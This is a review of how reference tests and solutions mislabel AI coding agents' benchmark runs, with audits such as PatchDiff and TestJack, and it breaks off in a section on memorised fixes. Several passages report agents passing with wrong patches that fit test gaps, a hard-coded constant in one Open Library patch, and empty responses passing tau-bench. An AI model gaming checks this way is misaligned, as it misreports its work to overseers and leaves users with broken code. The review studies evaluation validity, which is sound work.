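# Judging AI agents' runs against reference solutions and tests: how incomplete references mislabel them

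## What references are and how they can mislabel a run

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as reading files and running commands, and using the results to decide what to do next. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a scoring rule. The rule is usually automatic, and it usually compares the agent's work with a reference that people prepared beforehand, such as a set of tests, a worked solution, the expected final state of a database, or a record of how someone did the task before. A reference covers only part of what the task requires and only some of the ways to do it, so the comparison may pass incorrect work (a wrong accept, or false positive), fail correct work (a wrong reject, or false negative), or give the same mark to two attempts of very different quality.

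### How a past code change becomes a task

A run, or trajectory, is the full record of one attempt. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) divides each step of a run into the agent's reasoning, the response or action it proposes, the action it takes (such as an edit or a command) and what the environment returns. Runs that fix a problem in a real software project often exceed 40 steps. The outcome is separate from this record. In an example from Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a booking agent ends its run by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

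Most of the evidence on mislabelled runs concerns coding agents, and much of it concerns one family of benchmarks. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) built its tasks from work that programmers had already finished. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. A developer who resolves an issue submits a pull request, a bundle of proposed changes, and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it. Many pull requests contain both the repair and new tests for it.

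Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed a test file. For each one, the text of the issue became the task statement, and the code just before the change became the repository snapshot. They sorted the changed lines by file path. Lines in files with "test" or a similar word in the path went into a test patch, and the remaining lines became the gold patch, which is the reference solution. The agent gets the task statement and works in the snapshot, without seeing either patch.

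Next they ran the tests before and after applying the gold patch. A test that fails before and passes after is a fail-to-pass test, which checks for the requested change. A test that passes both times is a pass-to-pass test, which checks that existing behavior still works. They kept only tasks with at least one fail-to-pass test, which left 2,294. Grading repeats the procedure with the agent's patch in place of the gold patch. The agent gets no credit unless every test of both kinds passes, and a missing result counts as a failure.

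The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so in a typical task only one test checks whether the agent resolved the issue. The other 51 all come from test files that the original pull request edited. If an agent's patch breaks something tested only in other files, the grading does not detect it.

In most collections of this kind, the before-and-after comparison is also the only check a task must pass to be included. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that this check shows only that the reference fix passes and the original code fails. It doesn't show that every correct fix would pass or that every incorrect fix would fail. Some benchmarks add human screening. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers examined 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for vague statements and unfair tests,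 which led to a subset of 500. Zhang and colleagues note that even human screening misses many faulty tests.

### Where the right answer comes from

Tests are taken from finished work because of an old difficulty in software testing, the test oracle problem, which is how to know the right output for a given input. The oracle is the part of a test that judges whether the output is right. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) explains the problem with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Anyone can feed it 1900 and see that it returns "false", but to judge that answer, the tester must know that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

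A tester can work without a full specification. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) uses a partial oracle, which only specifies whether a given test should pass on a given version of the code. Even then, one engineer's oracle may differ from another's. A merged pull request supplies these verdicts with little extra work, because its developers have already decided which tests should pass. But they decided this only for their own patch and had no reason to consider other patches that might have solved the problem. Agents are harder to judge because, as Huo and colleagues observe, the same request can have several equally acceptable responses, so there may be no single expected output to write down.

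### Four kinds of reference

**Tests** check how the finished code behaves, so in principle its author can write it in any way. Jimenez and colleagues list that freedom among their benchmark's advantages.

**A reference solution** helps validate the tests. Anthropic recommends writing one for every task to prove that the task is solvable and that the graders work. An evaluator can also compare the agent's patch with the reference, either by reading the two side by side or by running both on the same inputs. The evaluator may then mistake a harmless difference for an error.

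**An expected end state** suits tasks that change records. In one retail task from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service agents, the agent may hold any conversation and look up any data. It succeeds if its only change to the database is to return one particular item and refund one particular card, and if its replies contain the figures "54.04" and "41.64". In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) describe the general form, in which a gold sequence of tool calls produces the target state and any other sequence that reaches it is equally correct. An end state can still mislabel a run. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, a model of late 2025, failed a flight-booking task in the successor benchmark τ²-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected one. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed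 the opposite error in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, where an agent that returns empty responses passes the τ-bench tasks with deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket.

**A reference path** is a sequence of actions that the evaluator expects the agent to follow. It is the only one of these references that concerns the run itself. Anthropic found that checking runs against such a path is too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee.

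### Three sets of behaviour

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, a study of wrong patches that pass coding benchmarks, use a notation that helps to locate these errors. Take three sets of behaviour:

- T, the behaviour that the tests check;
- P, the behaviour that the task requires, whether the statement spells it out or it follows from the statement and the documented behaviour of the project;
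- G, the behaviour of the reference solution.

D is the behaviour of the patch under judgment. The patch is correct if D contains all of P, and it passes if D contains all of T.

A wrong accept therefore has everything in T but lacks something in the part of P outside T, where the tests are weak. For example, in a task from pandas, a data-analysis library, Zhang and colleagues found a patch that passed every original test but ignored an argument called `into`.

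A wrong reject has everything in P but lacks something in T that is outside P, so the test is too strict. OpenAI describes an example from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. In the issue, a user reports that a function ignores its `copy` argument and asks whether they have missed something. The hidden test requires a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers settled on in the pull request discussion, which the agent can't access.

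Every possible patch gets the right label only if T and P coincide. Zhu and colleagues call this condition outcome validity, which means that a result should be positive if and only if the agent succeeded at the task.

G usually contains more than P. The developers had to make incidental choices, such as how to word a message or handle an input that nobody mentioned, and a correct solution need not copy them. The reference solution must pass its own tests to be admitted to the benchmark, so T lies inside G, and anything T requires beyond P is one of these incidental choices. The admission check cannot detect such overly strict tests, because the only fix it runs is the reference solution, which includes those choices. It also cannot detect most weak tests, since the only wrong code it runs is the original code, and a wrong patch can be much closer to correct.

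Yao and colleagues assume for their audit that T lies inside P and P inside G, which limits the audit to wrong accepts. They say explicitly that this assumption can fail. Tests may go beyond the task, and the reference solution may miss a requirement. In the second case, a fair test of that requirement would look faulty because the reference solution fails it.

Deciding what belongs in P is harder than the formulas make it look. One task in the coding benchmark DeepSWE asks for a program that writes its output to a destination such as `csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv`. The task statement does not make clear what should happen if the file name contains a colon. The reference solution handles that case, but many agents' patches do not, and no official test checks it. Yao and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the statement and do not count the patches as wrong, but another auditor might count them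 as wrong. Every measured rate of wrong accepts or wrong rejects therefore depends on how someone interprets P.

### One task, four runs

In an invented example, a project contains the function `is_leap_year(year)`, which returns true whenever 4 divides the year. According to the issue, the function returns true for 1900, and century years should follow the Gregorian calendar. The developers' fix adds the rule that a century year is a leap year only if 400 divides it. The fix also raises an error for years below 1, which nobody requested. One fail-to-pass test checks that the function returns false for 1900. Two pass-to-pass tests check that it returns true for 2024 and false for 2023.

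The right answer for the year 2000 is therefore in P but not in T, and the error for year 0 is in G but not in P.

The reference path comes from one earlier successful run and has four steps: search for the function, open its file, edit the condition, and run the project's existing date tests.

- **Direct and correct.** The agent follows those same four steps and writes the full rule.
- **Correct but wasteful.** The agent finds the function, opens its file and then reads five unrelated files. It makes an edit with a syntax error, runs the tests, runs them twice more without changing anything, corrects the edit and runs them again. That makes 13 steps. The five irrelevant files and the two repeated test runs contributed nothing.
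- **Wrong but passing.** The agent takes the same four steps as the direct run but writes that no century year is a leap year. The function now returns false for 2000, which the original code got right.
- **Correct by an unusual route.** The agent finds and opens the function, then writes and runs a script that compares it with Python's own calendar library for the years 1 to 3000. The two disagree on 23 years, all of them century years. The agent reads the three places in the project that call the function, to make sure that none relies on the old answers. It replaces the function's body with a call to the library, reruns the script, finds no disagreement and deletes the script. That takes ten steps, and the agent never runs the date tests.

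Suppose the path check requires the four reference steps in order but allows extra steps between them (other matching rules would change some labels). Suppose also that the step count flags any run longer than eight steps, twice the length of the reference path.

| Run | Final code | Hidden tests alone | Single reference path | Step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct and correct | Right | Pass | Match | 4, accepted |
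| Correct but wasteful | Right | Pass | Match | 13, flagged |
| Wrong but passing | Wrong for 2000 | Pass | Match | 4, accepted |
| Correct by an unusual route | Right | Pass | No match | 10, flagged |

The direct run and the wrong run have identical labels in all three columns, so no combination of these measures would separate them, but a single test of the year 2000 would. The unusual run included that test in its script, so in this respect it tested its own work better than the benchmark did. Yet the path check and the step count both mark it down, the step count because it counts reading the function's callers the same as repeating a failed test.

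The tests accept all four runs, but they would reject all four if the developers had also tested the error their fix raises for year 0. That test would fail on the original code and pass on the fix, so it would enter the benchmark as an ordinary fail-to-pass test. Jimenez and colleagues try to screen out tests that call functions or classes introduced by the fix, because nobody could guess the names, but the year-0 test calls nothing new and would not be screened out. Three of the runs would be wrongly rejected. The wrong run would be correctly rejected, but for a reason unrelated to its mistake.

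### Correctness and quality of process

Whether the final code is right and whether the agent worked well are separate questions. In the example, the tidy run produces wrong code, while the wasteful run produces correct code. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which SWE-bench labels two agents' runs on the same issue "resolved". One agent explores the code in a few targeted steps, finds the cause, makes a minimal fix and verifies it. The other tries similar edits over and over until something works.

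Anthropic advises that it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the path it took. This conflicts only partly with the case for looking at process. Anthropic objects to failing a run because it departed from a prescribed sequence, but its sample evaluations still record the number of turns, tool calls and tokens. Sahoo and colleagues partly share that objection, since they hold that a single reference run cannot represent the variety of correct strategies, but they also object to grading only the outcome. Keren and colleagues, who do grade only the outcome, acknowledge that checking the end state overlooks efficiency.

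This omission matters in practice. Collections of runs for training new agents commonly keep every run that passed, so the new agents learn to imitate lucky runs as well as sound ones. An agent that succeeds by trial and error may also be a poor choice where tests are expensive or where it cannot undo its actions.

Evaluators who judge the process still need a sound verdict on the result. An evaluator who takes "passed the tests" to mean "correct" would list the incorrect leap-year run among the efficient ones. If they then built a new reference path from passing runs, they would probably include that run.

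## Weak tests and the wrong patches they accept

### Plausible patches before language models

Researchers in automated program repair encountered wrong accepts long before coding agents existed. Older repair tools take a buggy program and a set of tests, try many small edits, and keep an edit if the program then passes every test. Researchers call such a patch "plausible", a deliberately weaker word than "correct". GenProg, one of the best-known tools, generates patches by mutating and recombining them, and its developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs in C programs.

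Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined those patches and found a correct one for only 2 of the 105 bugs. For 37 of the 55 "fixed" bugs, the patched program gave wrong output even on the test inputs. Some of the test scripts missed this because they checked only that the program exited without an error code. The other 18 bugs had a plausible patch, but for 16 of them the patch was still wrong. Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or returning early from a function. Deleting a block where the program crashes stops the crash, but it also removes whatever the block was there to do.

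Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 of the bugs, more than GenProg did. They also added tests to the test suites that exposed GenProg's wrong patches, and when they ran GenProg again on those bugs, it produced no patches.

Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, ran a more controlled experiment on 998 buggy programs that students had submitted in a beginners' C course. Each program came with two independent test suites. The instructor had written one from the text of the assignment, and a tool had generated most of the other so as to run every branch of a reference solution. Smith and colleagues gave the repair tools one suite and graded the resulting patches with the other. The patches often broke behaviour that the first suite left untested, and more so when that suite covered less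 of the code. (The students overfitted to the tests in the same way when they repaired their own programs.)

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) points out that an agent on a benchmark like SWE-bench is in a different position from a repair tool. A repair tool searches for patches that pass the tests, so it tends to find gaps in them. The agent works from the issue and never sees the hidden tests, so nothing steers its mistakes towards the gaps, though sampling many attempts and keeping one that passes would bring back some of that pressure. The agent's wrong patch passes when the tests happen not to cover its mistake, and how often this occurs has to be measured separately for agents.

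### How a wrong patch gets through

In a typical task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, a user creates the point (1, 2) with automatic evaluation switched off, and the library stops with the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", even though both coordinates are real. This happens because, with evaluation off, the function that extracts a number's imaginary part always returns something that Python treats as true. The reference solution checks explicitly whether the imaginary part is nonzero. An agent called CodeStory instead wrote a patch that skips the whole check whenever evaluation is off.

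CodeStory's patch fixes the reported case. With evaluation off, ordinary points no longer raise the error, and the hidden tests pass. But the patch also accepts points that have an imaginary coordinate, which both the original code and the reference solution reject. Wang and colleagues caught this mistake with a test that includes such a point, which none of the hidden tests do.

In other tasks, the tests miss a second place in the code where the new feature must work. One DeepSWE task requires a new kind of cookie store for HTTPX, a Python library for sending web requests, to work anywhere the library accepts a `cookies` argument. A programmer can supply cookies when creating a client or for a single request, but the official tests only supply them when creating a client. Yao and colleagues had 42 passing runs on this task, and nine of them produced code that crashes when the store is passed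 with a single request, because the code that merges cookies there still expects the old type.

### Reading patches: SWE-Bench+

Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) carried out an early manual check of agents' patches in *SWE-Bench+*. They took patches from SWE-agent running GPT-4, which led the SWE-bench leaderboard at the time, and kept the 251 whose logs showed that every test had passed. Three of the researchers independently compared each patch with the gold patch and settled disagreements by discussion. They attributed 78 of the passes (31.1%) to weak tests. Of these 78 patches, 32 were incorrect, 37 were incomplete, and 9 changed different files or functions than the developers had.

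The best-known result of the study is that the agent's success rate falls from 12.47% to 3.97%, and it is easy to take this as the effect of weak tests. Less than half of it is. The starting figure stands for 286 tasks out of 2,294, of which 35 dropped out because their logs did not confirm a pass. Another 82 dropped out because the issue or its comments already contained the solution. A leaked solution makes a task too easy, but it doesn't make the patch wrong. The 78 weak-test cases account for 3.4 of the 8.5 points. (One passage of the paper gives the final rate as 5.49%, but the 91 patches that remain are 3.97% of 2,294.)

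Judging patches by reading them can also lead to mistakes. A patch that changes a different file from the developers' patch is suspicious but not necessarily wrong, since a bug can often be fixed in several places. Even the study's leading example of an incorrect patch looks doubtful. The issue asks for a way to iterate through an ordered set in reverse in the web framework Django. According to Aleithan and colleagues, the gold patch reverses the entire dictionary behind the set, whereas the agent's patch reverses only the dictionary's keys, so the outputs are entirely different. But reversing a dictionary in Python yields its keys in reverse order, so the difference they describe would not by itself change the result. Running both versions would have quickly settled the question.

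### Running both fixes: PatchDiff

Wang and colleagues did run them, on 877 patches that three agents (CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands) had produced for SWE-bench Verified. All of the patches had passed the hidden tests.

They first ran the project's existing test files that SWE-bench leaves out, ignoring tests that gave unstable results and tests of coding conventions, such as a ban on trailing spaces. After these exclusions, 68 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the reference solution passes. In one Django task, CodeStory changed how the framework encodes session data in an old format, and the existing decoding function could no longer read the result. The project already had a test for this in a file that SWE-bench doesn't run.

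PatchDiff is a tool for finding mistakes that no existing test covers. It looks for an input on which the agent's patch and the reference patch behave differently. It first runs the project's tests with each patch and records which functions call which. It then selects up to ten functions that the existing tests call directly and that lead to the changed code in the fewest steps. For each function, GPT-4o mini receives both patches and the surrounding code, and writes ten test files meant to pass with one patch and fail with the other. It can try twice to repair tests that fail with both. A test counts if, over 20 runs with each patch, it passes every time with one and fails at least once with the other.

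PatchDiff found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). If all 260 were wrong, the agents' success rates would drop by 17.3 points on average, and LearnByInteract's lead over OpenHands would shrink from 7.2 points to 2.2.

A patch can differ from the reference solution and still be correct, because it need not copy the reference's incidental choices. Wang and colleagues therefore examined a sample of 77 of the diverging patches by hand, using the issue, the project and the test results.

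Twenty-two patches (28.6%) were certainly wrong. Eleven of these solved the reported problem but broke something else, six solved it only for some inputs, and five contained needless harmful changes or plain coding errors. Only four patches were certainly right. Two of those differed from the reference solution because the reference included an unrelated change, and the other two differed because the test used an input for which the program has no defined behaviour.

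They could not decide about the remaining 51. In a typical case from the plotting library Matplotlib, the user can't save a figure to disk because one of its parts, the canvas, can't be saved. CodeStory's patch leaves the canvas out and sets it to nothing on loading, which is common practice. With the reference solution, the canvas is still accessible after loading. The issue doesn't say whether it should be, and a user might or might not care.

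To estimate how many passing patches are wrong overall, they assumed the sample was representative. Applying 28.6% to the 260 diverging patches gives about 74. They added 23 patches that had failed the project's other tests but that PatchDiff had not flagged, for a total of about 97 out of 877, or 11.0%. On this estimate, the agents' published success rates were 6.4 percentage points too high (the abstract gives 6.2).

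That calculation counts all 51 undecided patches as acceptable. Counting them all as wrong would give about 31%. PatchDiff can also miss differences, since a small model's failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists. The 11.0% is therefore closer to a lower bound than to a best estimate, though the 28.6% used to calculate it comes from only 77 reviewed patches and has a margin of error of about nine points.

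### Starting from the task statement: TestJack

Yao and colleagues published a much larger audit in October 2026. Their method, TestJack, also runs the agent's patch against the reference solution, but each test must come from the task statement. They give an audit agent (GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort) one passing run at a time, along with the task statement, the reference solution and the official tests.

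1. The audit agent splits the statement into separate requirements and checks which parts of the patch the official tests never execute.
2. It writes a test for a requirement that the patch may violate.
3. It runs the test on the reference solution. If the reference fails, the test is of no use.
4. It runs the test on the agent's patch. If the patch passes, nothing has been shown.
5. If the patch fails, a second agent reviews the test with the statement as the only authority. It must reject a test that demands, say, an exact error message which neither the statement nor the project's public documentation asks for.

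A test that meets all these requirements is a witness, an executed example of the error that anyone can rerun. The audit agent gets at most three attempts per run to find one. If it finds none, the run still counts as a pass.

The audit covered 8,862 runs by six 2026 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all since superseded. Of the 4,487 runs that had passed, it refuted 1,545 (34.4%). Counting those as failures lowers the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

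| Benchmark | Passing runs | Refuted | Share refuted | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SkillsBench (13 tasks) | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-Marathon (2 tasks) | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| All | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% | 50.6% → 33.2% |

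DeepSWE supplies four fifths of the refuted runs, so the headline figure mostly reflects that one benchmark. The share is 18.6% across the other four benchmarks combined. The SWE-Marathon row is weak evidence because it is based on only two tasks.

DeepSWE's rate is high even though it wrote its tasks and tests from scratch to avoid the weak tests that come with old pull requests. The size of the tasks probably explains part of this. They ask for whole features with many separate requirements, and a run that misses any one of them is wrong. If, for illustration, an agent had a 2% chance of missing each requirement that the tests leave unchecked, it would get something wrong in about 10% of runs with 5 such requirements and in about 45% with 30. Longer tasks therefore need much better tests to keep the same rate of wrong accepts.

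#### A missing database column

One refuted run is on a SWE-bench Pro task from Navidrome, a music server. SWE-bench Pro is built like SWE-bench but has larger changes and human-reviewed tests. The task is to track each album's image files so that other programs can show alternative covers. The task statement explicitly requires a new database column for the file paths and a rescan of all media by the server afterwards.

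The benchmark grades this with a single test, which checks that the scanner reports `cover.jpg` when it goes through a folder containing that file. GPT-5.6's patch reports the file. It also adds a field to the album record in the code to hold the paths, but it never creates the matching database column, so the server has nowhere to store them. The test still passes because it doesn't use the database.

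The witness sets up a temporary database with Navidrome's own upgrade procedure and checks for the column, which is present with the reference solution but missing with the agent's patch. Navidrome's existing storage tests also fail on the agent's patch because the column doesn't exist. As with the Django session data, the project already had tests that would have caught the error, but the benchmark didn't include them.

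#### The cheaper version

To avoid auditing every run separately, Yao and colleagues also tried a procedure with fewer audits on DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon. First, an agent that has seen neither the reference solution nor any patch compares the task statement with the official tests and writes tests for what they miss. Then, three times per task, the procedure picks a surviving run at random, audits it in depth, and replays any witnesses on all the other runs of that task. In the HTTPX cookie task, the first stage refuted 11 of the 42 passing runs. The three audits refuted another 13, including one whose patch dropped the secure-connection-only restriction on some cookies when importing them from an older store.

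This version recovered 72.4% of the full audit's refutations at 15.4% of the cost, about $4,000 in all. But it refuted 1,863 of the 2,931 passing runs, compared with 1,265 for the full audit, and only 49.2% of those 1,863 runs were also refuted by the full audit.

Yao and colleagues attribute this mainly to vague task statements. By their count, 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks leave some requirement open. One asks for a flag that shows whether a log display in Textual, a library for building text interfaces, is following the newest entries. It doesn't define the flag's value when automatic scrolling is off. In that case the flag is false in the reference solution, but in all 30 runs it is true if the newest entry is in view, which is just as sensible. When a test that assumes one answer to such a question is replayed on all of a task's runs, it fails every run that chose the other answer.

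That accounts for some of the disagreement, but some of the extra refutations may point to real errors that the full audit missed in its three attempts. The comparison can't separate the two cases because it uses the full audit as the standard.

### If the reference solution or the reviewer is wrong

Yao and colleagues report no human check of their verdicts. The closest check comes from Zhang and colleagues, who also confirm wrong accepts with executed counterexamples, but on different tasks. Two of them judged 15 such patches without knowing the verdicts. One found 10 incorrect and the other found 12. If TestJack's refutations held up equally well, the true share would be about 23% to 28% instead of 34.4%. Fifteen patches from another method are weak evidence for a correction, but they do suggest that an executed counterexample can wrongly refute a correct patch.

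Passing on the reference solution establishes only part of what a witness needs, because it shows how the reference behaves and the reference may be wrong. If the reference misses a requirement, fair tests of that requirement fail on it and are dropped at the third step, so the audit counts too few wrong accepts. If the reference does something nobody asked for, a test for that behaviour passes on the reference and fails on a correct patch that doesn't do it. Only the reviewer can then prevent a false refutation. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark for tests that agents write themselves, measures three abilities separately: whether a test recognises the reference fix, whether it accepts other correct patches and whether it rejects incorrect ones. TestJack guarantees that every witness recognises the reference fix, but leaves the reviewer to judge whether it would accept other correct patches.

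The reviewer, also a language model, can judge a patch more easily when the statement spells out the requirement, as with the Navidrome column, than when the requirement is only implied. If most of the models skip an implied requirement, the cheaper version of TestJack treats the statement as ambiguous and does not count the omission against them. This avoids penalizing agents for failing to guess unstated intentions, but it also excuses any mistake that most models share. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that an agent may understand a requirement but skip it because it was told to keep its changes small.

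Yao and colleagues show what careful reviewing involves with a task from Open Library, an online book catalogue. The task concerns moving readers' notes from one book record to another when the destination already holds a note by the same reader. The function must report how many notes failed to move, but GPT-5.6's patch reports 1 whenever there is any conflict. It passes because the hidden test has exactly one conflict. Someone could read the task statement as asking for this, since it describes its example as recording "one failure", although the constant looks like a blatant trick. Yao and colleagues therefore base their verdict on two other cases. In one, a note with no conflict stays behind when it should have moved, and in the other, a function that the patch didn't change still deletes notes it should keep. A hastier reviewer might have rejected the patch for the constant alone, or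 accepted it because of the statement's wording.

The audit looks only for wrong accepts, so it can only lower a score. The 4,375 runs that failed the official tests still count as failures, even if some failed a test that was too strict. The 33.2% is therefore the official score after removing the passes that TestJack refuted, not an estimate of how many tasks the agents actually solved.

### Why the estimates differ so much

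Published rates of wrong accepts range from under 8% to over 30%. The figures below are all for one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and still show much of this spread. The fourth comes from *SWE-ABS* (2026), which strengthens the benchmark's tests and reruns leaderboard patches on them.

| Who counted | Whose patches | What counts as wrong | Share of passing patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | GPT-5.6 | Fails a reviewed test based on the statement | 7.6% |
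| Wang and colleagues | Three agents | Fails an existing project test that the reference passes | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same | Certainly wrong on manual review (estimate) | 11.0% |
| *SWE-ABS* | Top 30 leaderboard agents | Fails the strengthened tests | 19.8% |
| Aleithan and colleagues | GPT-4 | Looks incorrect or incomplete beside the gold patch | 22.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | Three agents | Behaves differently from the reference in some test | 29.6% |

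Three of these rows cover the same 877 patches, and their rates range from 7.8% to 29.6% only because they use different definitions of a wrong patch. In general, the more closely a method requires patches to match the reference solution, the more it rejects, because it also counts harmless differences as errors. Methods that judge patches by what the task requires give lower rates.

The share of accepted patches that count as wrong rises again when the task is taken to require more than the issue asks. *SWE-Gate* (2026) tests patches against constraints from code review as well as against the issue. Of 644 patches from four models that passed the functional tests, 221 (34.3%) broke one of these constraints. The closeness to TestJack's 34.4% is a coincidence, because TestJack would accept a patch that does everything the issue asks but violates a review constraint.

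These percentages don't measure how serious the errors are. The Navidrome patch, which leaves a feature unable to store its data, counts as one wrong accept. So does one refuted run in the HTTPX task, which sends protected cookies over encrypted WebSocket connections as well as over HTTPS, although the statement allows only HTTPS.

The benchmark affects the rate about as much as the definition does. With the same audit procedure, TestJack's share rises from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 43.5% on DeepSWE, although the mix of models also changes. The 26.1% that Zhang and colleagues report comes from tasks meant for training agents and counts identical patches only once. A rate from one benchmark is a poor guide to the rate on another, especially if the tasks differ in length.

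The effect of the model is less clear. Among the three agents that Wang and colleagues compared, the share of passing patches that failed other project tests ranged only from 7.2% to 8.4%. In *SWE-Gate*, GPT-5.5 broke a constraint in 67 of its 227 passing patches (29.5%), somewhat below the average for all four models. The table gives a lower figure for GPT-5.6 than for GPT-4, but this may not mean that newer models get fewer wrong patches accepted, because one figure comes from executed tests and the other from people reading patches.

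Wang and colleagues left two thirds of their sample undecided, even after reading the issue and the code and discussing the doubtful patches. Their estimate ranges from 11% to 31% depending only on how these undecided patches are counted. The automated audits give each patch one of two labels, so they also label patches that nobody can decide. TestJack normally lets a patch keep its pass when a question about it is unresolved. With strengthened tests like those of *SWE-ABS*, the same patch fails if any added test happens to settle the question differently.

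## Strict tests and the correct patches they reject

An auditor can prove that a passing patch is wrong by running one input on which it misbehaves. Showing that a failing patch is correct is harder, because the failure looks the same whether the patch is wrong or the test is too strict. The auditor has to decide what the task statement requires and then check whether the test requires more.

### How a test comes to fit only one fix

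When developers test their own change, they already know what they named the new function and how they worded the error message. The issue was often written before they made these decisions. OpenAI points out in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) that maintainers and contributors often discuss a change at length before it is merged, so the issue, the code and the tests don't always match.

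The clearest cases involve tests that require specific names. Pylint checks Python code, and its companion program pyreverse draws diagrams of a program's classes. In the issue behind the task pylint-4551, a user asks pyreverse to show the types that programmers declare for arguments, as in `a: str`. The developers' fix adds a function called `get_annotation`, which their test file imports, but the issue never mentions that name. An agent can read the declared types correctly without a function of that name, but then the import fails before any test in the file runs, and the patch is rejected without any check of the diagrams. The screening that Jimenez and colleagues used against unguessable names missed this one.

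SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` finds the numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder after division by p. According to the statement of the task sympy-18199, the function misses the solution x = 0 when p divides a. But the pull request behind the task also closed two other issues with the function and added support for values of p that aren't prime. The tests cover all three issues, so an agent that adds only the missing zero, which is all the statement asks for, fails. OpenAI often saw models fail this way.

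Both examples are from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI calls the pylint test narrow, because it enforces an implementation detail, and the SymPy tests wide, because they check functionality the statement leaves out. (In July it renamed the categories "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts", so the second name now places the fault in the statement.) Both kinds are strict tests, because they require something outside P, the behaviour the task requires.

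A test can also be too narrow about what the program outputs. *PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) describes a task from the astronomy library Astropy in which a user asks for an exception that names the missing columns. The test accepts only the developers' exact sentence. Sometimes the developers had to choose a value that nobody had discussed. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django, where a date field crashes if someone submits an extremely large year. The test requires the field to return the string "0-0-0". A patch that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

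Developers also tend to fix neighbouring code when they resolve an issue. One issue in Moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing, is a request to return long lists of accounts in pages. The hidden tests require the same for lists of organizational units, which the issue doesn't mention. Zhang and colleagues examined 40 attempts at this task by a small model. Thirty failed only the test for organizational units. One attempt passed, and it was the only one that changed how those units are listed.

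Language models that see the reference solution while writing tests can also make those tests too strict. According to the review *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), *SWE-ABS* inspected the tests it had added to SWE-bench Verified and found that in 53 of the 500 tasks, some of them depended on particular behaviour of the reference patch. It revised or removed those tests before reporting its main results.

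### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. It selected the 138 tasks that its 2025 model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

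They found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. The tests were too narrow in 35.5% and too wide in 18.8%, and the other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems. (At the top of its article OpenAI describes the whole 59.4% as tasks whose tests reject correct solutions, but its own breakdown clearly supports this only for the narrow and wide tests, which make up 54.3%.)

That percentage is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and strict tests can themselves cause failures. Suppose that 15 of 100 tasks have strict tests, and that an agent fails 12 of those and 10 of the other 85. Tasks with strict tests then account for more than half of the agent's failures, though they make up only 15% of the benchmark.

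The audit does give a lower bound on the benchmark's error rate. The 59.4% corresponds to 82 tasks, which is 16.4% of the 500 even if every task that OpenAI didn't review is sound. That is above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%, given in its *SWE-bench Verified*.

Wang, Xu and He went through all 500 tasks and found 68 (13.6%) in which the pull request and the issue don't match. Of the 34 tasks that none of 131 leaderboard agents had solved, 14 (41.2%) were mismatched, compared with 5.7% of those that more than 100 agents had solved.

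The 13.6% from Wang, Xu and He measures something different from OpenAI's figure. Its largest group is pull requests that were themselves defective, for example because they introduced a bug that the developers had to fix later, and such defects don't always make the tests too strict. Wang, Xu and He list only one task whose tests require unstated exact wording, while OpenAI found narrow tests in about 49 of 138 tasks. Wang, Xu and He relied mainly on the discussion around each change, where people rarely mention the exact string in a test. To find narrow tests, an auditor has to go through the individual checks.

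### Passing by memory

An agent can pass a strict test without guessing if it already knows the original fix. Model developers train on the code and release notes of public projects, including those used in SWE-bench.

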